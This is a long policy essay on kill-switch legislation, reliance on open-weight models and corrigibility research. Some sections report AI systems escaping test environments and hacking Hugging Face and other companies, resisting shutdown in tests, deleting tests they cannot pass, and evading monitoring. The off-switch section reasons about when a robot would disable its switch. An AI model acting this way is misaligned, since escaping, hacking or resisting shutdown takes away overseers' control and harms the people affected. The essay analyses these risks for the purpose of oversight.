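Many customers could fall back on Anthropic's other models, which kept working. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) also reports that open-weight coding models from Cohere, Moonshot and Zhipu immediately gave companies an alternative supplier. The best figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) calculated each developer's weekly share of the text that customers sent through it.

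| Developer | June 9–15 | June 23–29 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (GLM models) | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Tencent | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| MiniMax | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |

I doubt that the analysis's figures can support its conclusion that Zhipu took Anthropic's customers during the ban. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on June 16 at a tenth of Fable's price, which would have attracted customers anyway. MiniMax, which was not banned, lost more of its share than Anthropic did. Zhipu's starting share was also not really zero, since the same analysis shows an older GLM model with between 1% and 2% of total daily traffic.

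Anthropic's position looks even better when the comparison starts before Fable's launch. Its models handled about 4.6 trillion tokens (the word fragments companies use to measure text) in the first week of June and 5.6 trillion in the last week, when Fable was unavailable. At most, the OpenRouter data show that some customers tried a cheap new model while the best one was missing.

These customers could also still be cut off remotely, though by a different party, because OpenRouter passes their requests to companies that run the models on their own servers.

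Open-weight models kept gaining after the suspension ended on July 1, so the suspension is unlikely to be the main reason for their growth. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that in August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

### Price, privacy and a missing signal

Price is a simpler explanation. At the start of September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla estimates that open models handle about a third of real-world AI use but earn only 4% of the revenue. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, says this is because customers still pay for the most intelligent model until an open one can do the same task much more cheaply. List prices can mislead, though. GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens on a task for which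 GPT-5.5 needed 16,000, which shrinks its price advantage over GPT-5.5.

The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* adds privacy, security and the freedom to inspect and modify a model. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone. They have no signal, so they couldn't use a hosted model. The lack of signal also leaves their model without an oversight channel, even though no adversary is involved.

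Developers who run a model themselves remove the vendor's control over it, but they also take on the work the vendor would have done. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach finished products, and developers who stopped using them mostly cited the work of running them. Across all respondents, 27% complained about the cost of infrastructure and 24% about maintenance, while only 17% said the models were not good enough.

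### Buying sovereignty

"Sovereign AI" is AI that a government or company can control without depending on a foreign supplier. The idea was popular well before June 2026. *The State of Sovereign AI* (Gerosa, Hermansen and colleagues, 2025) found that data control and national security were the main reasons for interest in it, at 72% and 69%. In an autumn 2025 survey of 2,567 senior decision makers, reported by DigiconAsia, 95% called private or sovereign AI important to their strategy, but only 29% were making sovereign AI a concrete, near-term priority.

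In a 2026 survey commissioned by Cohere, more than half of the executives considered sovereign AI a priority, but many could not define it (Cohere, 2026). Surveys like this are better evidence of executives' attitudes than of what their companies buy.

The suspension alarmed governments. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called it "something that can happen with overreliance on certain models", as Axios reports in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, told reporters that the United States held a real kill switch over essential technologies and was willing to use it, according to Tom's Hardware. Christakis disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order may have been a legitimate security measure or a clumsy one but was not a deliberate strike at Europe. European buyers have reason to worry whatever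 Washington intended, because the model stopped working.

But even before the order, as CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out, the European Union had announced its plan to rely less on American cloud services, chips and AI models, so the ban strengthened an existing policy. The proposed law at the center of that policy would affect only public-sector purchases, and foreign cloud companies could still compete for nearly all of them if they showed that their services protected European interests.

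Private companies have moved less. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes several specialists who say that most European businesses still choose AI for its performance and value for money. Siemens uses China's DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European models, and Renault also uses suppliers from all three places. Raconteur expects more concern about sovereignty in regulated industries such as finance and energy, and at firms with valuable trade secrets.

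The European company with the most to gain is Mistral, in Paris. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told French lawmakers in May that depending on foreign models in the armed forces would do "irreparable" damage. After the suspension, he advised customers to own their technology "so you know that you're not going to be turned off" (Nolan, 2026, *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*). He had a commercial interest in giving that advice. Mistral released its latest model for download in October, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026), but it also rents out models on servers in Europe, and customers who rent them can be shut off by a French company instead of an American one. Mistral also relies partly on American chips and cloud services.

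Many purchases sold as sovereign change even less. HFS Research, a consultancy, complains that much sovereign AI consists of American chips, software and models in a local data center that an American company runs. This arrangement leaves most of the foreign dependence in place. Deloitte estimated in Fortune that the world would commit more than $100 billion to sovereign AI computing in 2026, but some of that money will pay for systems that a foreign vendor can still switch off.

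At least one large buyer, however, may discourage the use of open-source AI. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the US government, revised its standard contract clause for AI this summer. Technology companies objected, partly because the clause might exclude such models, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

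### What it costs to leave

Anyone who switches from a closed model to an open-weight one also gets a weaker model, though the gap is now a matter of months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a buyer who will not use a Chinese model faces a gap roughly twice as long.

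A lag measured this way grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. An average is therefore more useful than the lag on any single date, and Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. A company's own work is probably more like a private test.

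Limited hardware also means running a weaker model. On Mozilla's index, the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top model, and the best one that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below it.

Another calculation with invented numbers suggests why so few firms have stopped using hosted models altogether. Suppose the best hosted model is worth 100 a day to a firm and an open-weight model is worth 90. If the firm normally uses the hosted model and switches to the open one during a 19-day suspension, it loses 10 × 19 = 190, plus the cost of the sudden switch. If it uses the open model all year, it loses 10 × 365 = 3,650. With one such suspension a year, using the open model all year is better only if the sudden switch would cost more than 3,460, or about 35 days of the hosted model's work.

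So fear of being cut off is a good reason to keep an open-weight model ready, but most firms shouldn't rely on open-weight models alone because of it. Gartner's *First Take*, a note from the research company to heads of technology, similarly advises paying for backups and being able to switch models quickly. It also warns that going back to the same vendor's previous model is rarely enough.

This reasoning does not apply to two kinds of buyer. A firm that saves more than 10 a day by using the open model should use it even if no model is ever suspended. An army that loses its model during a battle may be unable to switch to another at any price.

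### After a ban

Criminals have a different reason to leave, because the developer of a hosted model can close their accounts. It is much harder to establish how many then move to local models, and there does not appear to be a public count. A company cannot see what users do after it bans them, and someone running a downloaded model at home has no vendor to report them.

A banned user can also open a new account or switch to another company. After the police raids on booter sites, customers mostly seem to have found new suppliers, and buyers of AI may well do the same. Running a strong model privately takes expensive hardware, and a criminal who rents it again depends on a company that can cut off access. Local models should therefore appeal most to people with money, technical skill and a strong need for secrecy, a description that fits government hackers better than petty fraudsters.

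There is better evidence of what such people could do. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had used security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser. The report does not show that criminals have used this capability.

The lag limits how long account bans and suspensions can be effective. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone could download from November 4, scored 337 on the index that Raschka used. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level was Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, in September. Within five months of the June order, the public had an open-weight model with a higher general score than Fable 5, though a general score does not measure hacking ability. The delay is still useful if defenders repair their systems in that time, but the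 June order made this harder because it also took the models away from defenders, as CEPA observed.

### Agents that nobody can call back

A developer could also deploy an AI agent and deliberately keep no means of stopping it. Some might do this to win trust, since people may be more willing to let an agent manage their funds if its maker cannot interfere with it. The same assurance probably attracted people to Tornado Cash. Other developers might want an agent that no court or rival could order them to shut down.

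An agent meant to run beyond its developer's reach can use an open-weight model, which no vendor can withdraw. Computing is a greater obstacle, because a large AI model needs powerful servers that somebody owns, whereas Tornado Cash's contracts run on Ethereum itself. Even if the developer has given up every password, whoever hosts the agent can still shut it down if they know what they are running and are willing to act.

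There is too little public evidence to say how many agents of this kind exist or how long they last. If its host refused to keep running it, an agent would need money and another host willing to run it. The authorities could therefore put pressure on the companies that rent out computing and those that handle payments. Restricting payments may have reduced spam more than most botnet takedowns did.

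The agent's maker is a third target, if the police can identify them. Dutch judges convicted Alexey Pertsev over Tornado Cash, and their reasoning could also apply to someone who released an agent without a way to stop it. However, a conviction would not stop the agent, and the maker could not help stop it even if a judge ordered them to.

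## Laws that would require an AI kill switch

Several lawmakers want AI companies to build a kill switch before anything goes wrong, because a judge cannot order a developer to use one that doesn't exist. California tried first with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million in computing. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions of it.

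The final version of SB 1047 limited the shutdown requirement to versions of a model that the developer controlled. Developers of open-weight models had feared that an earlier draft would make them responsible for copies on other people's computers. The bill also required developers to protect their models against theft and misuse, and companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut off a customer's resources.

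Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The same day he signed SB 896, which has the state's emergency services office study the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, according to the Governor of California (2024). A year later he signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require them to be able to shut down their models.

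On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in Congress. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved.

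### What H.R. 9917 would require

The text that Lieu posted, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules through CISA, the agency that warned about forged brake commands on American trains. Under those rules, a covered company would have to be able to:

- stop running a model
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky
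- shut the model down

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

The bill applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that she expects few companies to reach that revenue. She thinks the bill is aimed at developers of the most advanced models and the first companies to build products on them, rather than ordinary businesses that use those products.

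Four kinds of "covered incident" would allow the department to step in. The first is sabotage of a lawful order to shut a system down. The second is behavior that the system's developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage. The third is a system concealing an ability, intention or action from whatever monitors it or shuts it down. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or obtains its own weights without permission.

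The loss-of-control definition is broad enough to include some fairly ordinary failures. For example, a coding agent that deletes a test it cannot pass is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. The bill lets officials decide how serious a failure must be to warrant a response, but requires the response to be proportionate.

After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could order the company to use any of the required abilities. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance.

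A company that disagreed with an order would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to reply. If it did not reply, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. That court might suspend an order quickly, but it took 200 days to rule on Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon. H.R. 9917 sets no expiry date for a shutdown order.

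Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A year of the larger fine would total $7.3 billion, so a company that earned more than that a year from a model would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines for refusing. The department's power to ask the attorney general to sue would probably be more effective against such a company.

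### The incidents behind the bill

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents H.R. 9917 as a response to the Hugging Face breach and to the June suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill probably would not have applied to either event.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, while the bill counts only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the bill as meant for incidents like this one. The department could reasonably argue that the bill applies, because it defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which these models had left. However,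 the bill does not define "other structured testing". The unreleased model may also fall outside the bill, which covers technology that a company offers to others.

Anthropic and Meta models have since hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests, according to an August article republished in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The testing exception might therefore exclude the kind of incident that has made the bill seem urgent. The department could not easily fix this by itself, because the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, but not the definition of an incident.

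The events behind the June suspension do not fit the definition of a covered incident any better. Amazon researchers had shown a way around Fable's safeguards, but the model had not killed anyone, caused $100 million of damage, hidden anything or resisted shutdown. The department can order a stop only after it decides that a covered incident "has occurred", so Commerce would probably have had to use its export powers again.

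The fit may be poor partly because the text was drafted before OpenAI's disclosure. The posted text is dated July 13, eight days earlier.

### Copies outside the company's service

A developer that publishes weights but offers no access through an interface or hosted service would have no duties under H.R. 9917. Neither would a bank that runs a downloaded model for its own staff, because it does not offer the model to anyone else. A cloud company that hosts another developer's open-weight model could be covered if it earned enough from the model, but its customers could use the same model through a smaller host.

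Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, because a developer cannot fix a model after people have downloaded and changed it. He did not rule out making these models "part of the alert system" later. The department could add them when it updates the definitions, since the bill requires it to consider how developers release their weights.

A company that runs a large hosted service and also gives out copies of its models is a harder case, because the service makes it a covered company, which must be able to "shut down such technology". SB 1047 limited the equivalent duty to copies under the developer's control, but H.R. 9917 has no such limit. On a strict reading, a covered company could never publish the weights of a covered model or install one on computers it cannot reach. The bill has no exemption for the armed forces, so Anthropic would also need a way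 to switch off Claude on classified military systems, even though the lack of one was its best defense in California.

On a looser reading, the duty covers only the company's own service. Lieu's remarks about open weights support this reading, and the Pentagon would presumably insist on it. The law would then exempt on-premises copies as well as downloaded ones, so it would reward companies for giving up control, as the Napster rule did. With a test of intent like the one in Grokster, the law might still apply to a company that released weights to avoid it, but the bill has no such test.

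The revenue test has another gap. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the $500 million has to come from that model alone, Anthropic would not have been covered for Fable until January 2027, by which time it had already released successors. The department could close this gap by counting revenue from all of a company's covered models together.

### Who guards the switch

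H.R. 9917 does not require a company to secure its shutdown controls against intruders, to check who sent an order, or to test that the controls work. A technical defect that puts a company in violation does not count against it if the company repairs the defect within 30 days of discovering it, so a company could discover during an emergency that its switch was broken and face no fine if it fixed the switch in that time.

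The definition of a covered incident has a related flaw. It includes interference with a lawful shutdown order by anyone, so it would cover an attacker who blocked the switch. But it does not clearly cover an intruder who used the switch to turn off a model, because the model would have been working properly, and the company might not have to report the intrusion to the department.

CISA could fix much of this when it writes the rules. It must also publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, which would be a good place for advice on authentication and drills. The agency's warning about train brakes suggests it understands the problem. But companies can ignore voluntary standards. The bill also requires the department to consider the burden on small businesses and the risk to infrastructure, but doesn't mention hijacking.

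The bill avoids one serious danger because officials would send shutdown orders to a company's staff instead of directly to its servers. The staff could call back to confirm an order before acting on it. A forger would have to deceive them or break into the company's controls, as the attackers did at Stryker. Confirmation would probably take minutes, a short delay compared with the 15 days the company would have to report an incident.

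### Other proposals

By contrast, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to include a kill switch but would let the company decide whether to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On September 16, Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, did. Paul called it "crazy to get on the floor one day and regulate an entire industry", as quoted in Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy rejected that as a further delay.

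Paul's refusal blocked the shortcut but did not defeat the bill, though its prospects were poor anyway. Kennedy said there was "no appetite" for AI regulation among Senate Republicans. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted by Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

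*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 CSET article by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, lists proposals to require kill switches, including Senate bill S. 5417, which is probably Kennedy's, and a House bill by Representative Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican. Both bills were still proposals at that point.

On September 18, 2026, Newsom returned to the idea he had vetoed, issuing an executive order on independent oversight of AI companies and a possible kill switch. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The order itself does not require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

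Federal law might also override any California requirement. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting. Shutdown is not on that list, and one of the bill's sponsors has since proposed keeping stronger state laws. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The quotation in the headline continues "created in the US", which points to a limit on what Britain could do alone. Britain could make companies cut off British users, but could not easily stop a model running in Virginia.

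Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them and bring them to a safe stop. Those people normally work for the operator, so the law gives no outsider a remote switch. The requirement applies wherever the system runs, including on the customer's own computers, and the Act's exemption for open-source software does not extend to high-risk systems. Article 15 also requires these systems to resist unauthorized attempts to alter their use or performance, a requirement that H.R. 9917 lacks. Systems used only for military purposes are exempt from the Act.

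| Proposal | Who decides to stop a system | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | The developer | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| H.R. 9917, US House | The company, or Homeland Security after an incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | The company | Not passed; attempt to fast-track it failed in September |
| Kean's bill, US House | Not yet settled in law | Introduced, not passed |
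| California's 2026 order | Left to the advisers' recommendations | Under study, with no shutoff required |
| UK | Nobody under a special law | Government rejected the idea in September |
| Article 14, EU AI Act | The people overseeing the system | Law since 2024; makers' duties were due in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying them |

Lieu wants Congress to pass H.R. 9917 before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If Congress does not pass it by then, he can reintroduce it from a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair in November and will control the chamber from January.

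### From one account to a data center

Feldgoise and colleagues describe many possible kill switches with different owners, from the hardware that runs an AI system to the networks through which it acts, but most of these proposals are worded as if each model had a single switch. The table combines their hardware and network examples with the abilities in H.R. 9917 and with Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch, an account-level product described in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The product also blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work.

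| Level | Narrowest stop | Broadest stop | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | One request | A company's whole account | The vendor or the customer |
| Model | One capability | The whole model | Whoever hosts it |
| Network | One internet address | Connections among many addresses | Internet and cloud providers |
| Hardware | One chip | A data center | The data center's owner |

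The right kill switch depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a hosted model, the vendor can close the account without affecting other users. If an agent has escaped without its developer noticing, several owners may have to act together. If the agent still relies on a model on the developer's servers, the developer can stop the agent by shutting down the model, even if the agent's own program runs elsewhere. Stopping an agent that had copied the model's weights to another company's computers would require that company's help.

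H.R. 9917 covers only the first two levels, unless the same company also owns the network or the data center. SB 1047 would also have required firms that rent out computing to have a second switch, which could have worked even if the developer's controls had failed.

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that an official would have to find the source of an incident, choose the least disruptive way to end it, reach the person who can carry that out, and check that it worked. A law can prepare for this by requiring companies to keep contact details current and run joint drills. The audits in H.R. 9917 cover the last step fairly well, but the bill leaves officials to work out most of the others during an emergency.

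In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer, who says a local cutoff is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer calls stopping AI worldwide "an almost impossible thing to do", though he thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far.

### Objections and replies

The sponsors have said little about an enemy taking over the switch. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, defends the switch in general terms: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He argues that companies able to stop their agents will release them sooner and win customers who need that assurance. This is plausible for accidents, but the comparison with cars leaves out the risk of a stranger in another country triggering the shutdown, which nobody quoted in the sponsors' announcement addressed.

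Some remedies would make hijacking worse. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI safety center at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-center chip could be made to stop unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. An attacker could stop every chip that depended on these messages by blocking them for a little over a minute, whereas chips with month-long licenses renewed a week early could keep running through a week of blocking.

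Capture by a government is a more immediate concern, at least abroad. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), Reuters reported the day before Lieu introduced his bill that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch" on technology. A federal law with "kill switch" in its title would probably make that harder.

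Lieu replies that the government needs "clear authority and process". He has a point, because officials stopped Fable without such a law, and H.R. 9917 would add consultation, proportionate measures, a report to Congress and an appeal. But the bill would leave in place the export powers they used in June, so an administration could choose whichever law gave the company less protection. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech, which is a reason to take this risk seriously, even though the D.C. Circuit saw the motive differently.

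Paul objected that a kill switch requirement could cause collateral damage, and asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". Under H.R. 9917 they would not, since few medical programs cost $100 million in computing. But a hospital's software might depend on a model that does, and would fail if an order stopped that model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same worry for businesses. The sponsors' answer is the graduated response, which is a good answer where a vendor can move users to an earlier model. Anthropic's older models kept working during the June suspension, so many customers avoided the worst disruption.

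Requiring a switch also does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Vermeer thinks companies have too little incentive to do so, because a shutdown costs them money and helps their rivals. This is a bigger problem for Kennedy's bill than for Lieu's, because Kennedy's leaves the decision to the company. That keeps officials from abusing the switch, but the company has the most to lose from a shutdown.

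Someone also has to notice the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitoring never caught half of them and caught only eight every time. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Under its new procedure, staff must pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. This rule guards against hesitation, but anyone who could trigger convincing false alarms could use it to interrupt OpenAI's work.

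The last objection is that a mandate would drive users to models it does not cover. Lieu compares the bill to crash testing for cars and says it would not slow model development, but this does not address whether customers would leave. Customers' behavior so far suggests that most would stay. European companies have mostly kept choosing AI on performance and price, even after the June suspension. According to Bhargava, some businesses are already asking vendors for kill-switch terms in their contracts because they cannot unplug a system that runs on someone else's servers.

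But these customers want a switch they can use themselves, and H.R. 9917 would instead give one to the company and the government. The buyers most likely to leave are foreign governments, armed forces and criminals, who have the strongest reasons to fear an American order. They are a small share of users, but they include some of those the authorities would most want to be able to stop.

### Which switches would last

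Article 14 is the least exposed to hostile pressure. The operator controls the stop function and can use it on the spot, so in many cases there is no remote link for an enemy to jam or forge, and the operator has little reason to remove the function. It protects against accidents and failures the operator regrets, but nobody can use it against an operator who wants the system to keep running.

The kill switch required by H.R. 9917 would probably stay in place where a company hosts the model itself, because the company cannot remove its link to the model without ending the service it sells. A botnet operator likewise needs the command link to make money. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable in June showed that the basic ability already exists, so the main drawbacks for such a company would be having to build finer controls and losing the trust of customers who fear a shutdown order. Bhargava expects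 these controls to be costly and burdensome to build, particularly in existing products that were not designed for them.

The same law would be weakest for open weights and on-premises copies. To cover them, it would have to either ban their release or require controls in the chips that run them. A ban would bind American companies but leave Chinese models available for download. It would also take open models away from users with good reasons to want them, such as the East African farmers who use them to diagnose cassava disease without a phone signal.

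Kennedy's version would worry foreign buyers less because it would give officials no new power to order a stop. But it would leave the Commerce Department's existing powers unchanged, so buyers who understood the June episode might not be very reassured.

Congress could make H.R. 9917 more durable without changing whom it covers. It could require companies to verify shutdown orders through a second channel and to practice carrying them out. Orders could expire after seven days, the longest the department's review should take, unless officials renewed them with new reasons. These changes would each slow the government down or give a dangerous system another chance to restart. Letting an order expire after a week might be a serious mistake if the model had hidden its abilities from its monitors, but if the order arose from a dispute between the model's maker and the government, it could spare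 users most of the 19 days that Fable's users lost.

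## Designing AI to accept shutdown when the order may be hostile

A law can require a company to keep a shutdown switch, but the switch may be of little use if the AI system can interfere with it. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by those entitled to order them. It is separate from the oversight channel that carries the order, and shutdown depends on both. A working channel may still achieve nothing if the system is unwilling to stop and can disable the channel, copy itself elsewhere or talk its operators out of using it. Disposition doesn't matter for a stolen harvester, which can do none of these things, but an AI agent with internet access might be able to do all of them.

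Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that researchers have seen some of the most advanced models resist shutdown in simple test settings, but they think today's agents are too weak to be an immediate threat. In theory, an agent might resist because it can rarely achieve its goal after someone turns it off. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems suggesting that many goals would favor avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we can infer little about how a particular agent will behave from what most possible goals would favor, and that feasible technical fixes might remove the threat. Designers should therefore plan for the risk of resistance, even though it is not certain.

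### What corrigibility requires

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual definition of a corrigible system. Such a system tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system tends to repair it or at least report the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems. The researcher Max Harms points out in *AI Corrigibility Debate* that accepting shutdown is only part of corrigibility, because a system that shuts down on command might still manipulate people.

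For shutdown alone, Soares and colleagues set out five requirements. The agent's goals should lead it to:

- shut down when someone presses the button
- do nothing to prevent people from pressing it
- neither press the button itself nor cause anyone else to press it
- build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands
- otherwise pursue its normal task

The requirement about other agents matters a great deal in practice, because if an obedient agent has started a hundred helpers that ignore the button, its operators can stop only one of the 101 programs. Selection also cannot spread a willingness to shut down if systems fail to pass it on to the next generation.

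Goals that meet all five requirements are hard to write. Suppose an agent expects 10 points for continuing its task and 4 for shutting down when its programmers press a button. Deceiving them in a way that makes a press 20 percentage points less likely is then worth 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2 points to the agent. If shutting down earns 15 points instead, the agent gains by provoking a press, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. The two outcomes must be worth exactly the same for the agent to have no reason to steer towards either.

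This indifference leaves other gaps. An indifferent agent need not maintain equipment that it would use only while shutting down, or check that the orders it receives are correct. It would neither look for forged orders nor resist them.

Soares and colleagues also considered penalties for deception and for blocking the button. They rejected them because the agent would still have an incentive to deceive and would look for methods the penalties did not cover. They found no design that met all five requirements. Their model also assumes that the programmers press the button, so it does not address what an agent should do when someone else presses it.

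### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried to give an agent a reason to keep its off switch. In their model, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the proposed action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person judges correctly, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. Leaving the switch working is therefore worth 4 more than acting at once, because the person presses it only when the action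 would do harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an AI never does worse by waiting for a person's decision when that person is fully rational. The incentive to wait weakens as the person makes more mistakes. In their example, it would be irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. If presses of the switch are unrelated to whether the AI's action is good, they give the AI no information about it, and waiting cannot improve on the better of acting immediately and shutting itself down.

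They also give a formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about the action's value U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, Δ, is

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets an action of value U go ahead, and π′(U) measures how quickly that probability rises as actions get better. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person can reliably tell good actions from bad ones. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person intervened at random.

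Their model does not include a hostile party who can press the switch, but the numerical example can be extended to include one. Suppose that with probability p the robot's proposal reaches a hostile party who always presses the switch. Waiting then yields 6 only when the real person answers, so its expected value is 6(1 − p). This is less than the 2 from acting at once when p is above 2/3.

An enemy would therefore have to answer two proposals out of three before the robot had a reason to disable its switch. This threshold depends heavily on how confident the robot is. If it thinks the action is good with probability g, and g is above one half, the robot no longer benefits from waiting when p exceeds (1 − g)/g.

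| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a sound human | Share of hostile answers above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 67% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 11% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A robot that is nearly always sure of itself would disable its off switch if slightly more than one answer in a hundred were hostile. Its owner could then no longer use the switch either, so an enemy could take away the owner's control by forging orders, without anyone redesigning the robot.

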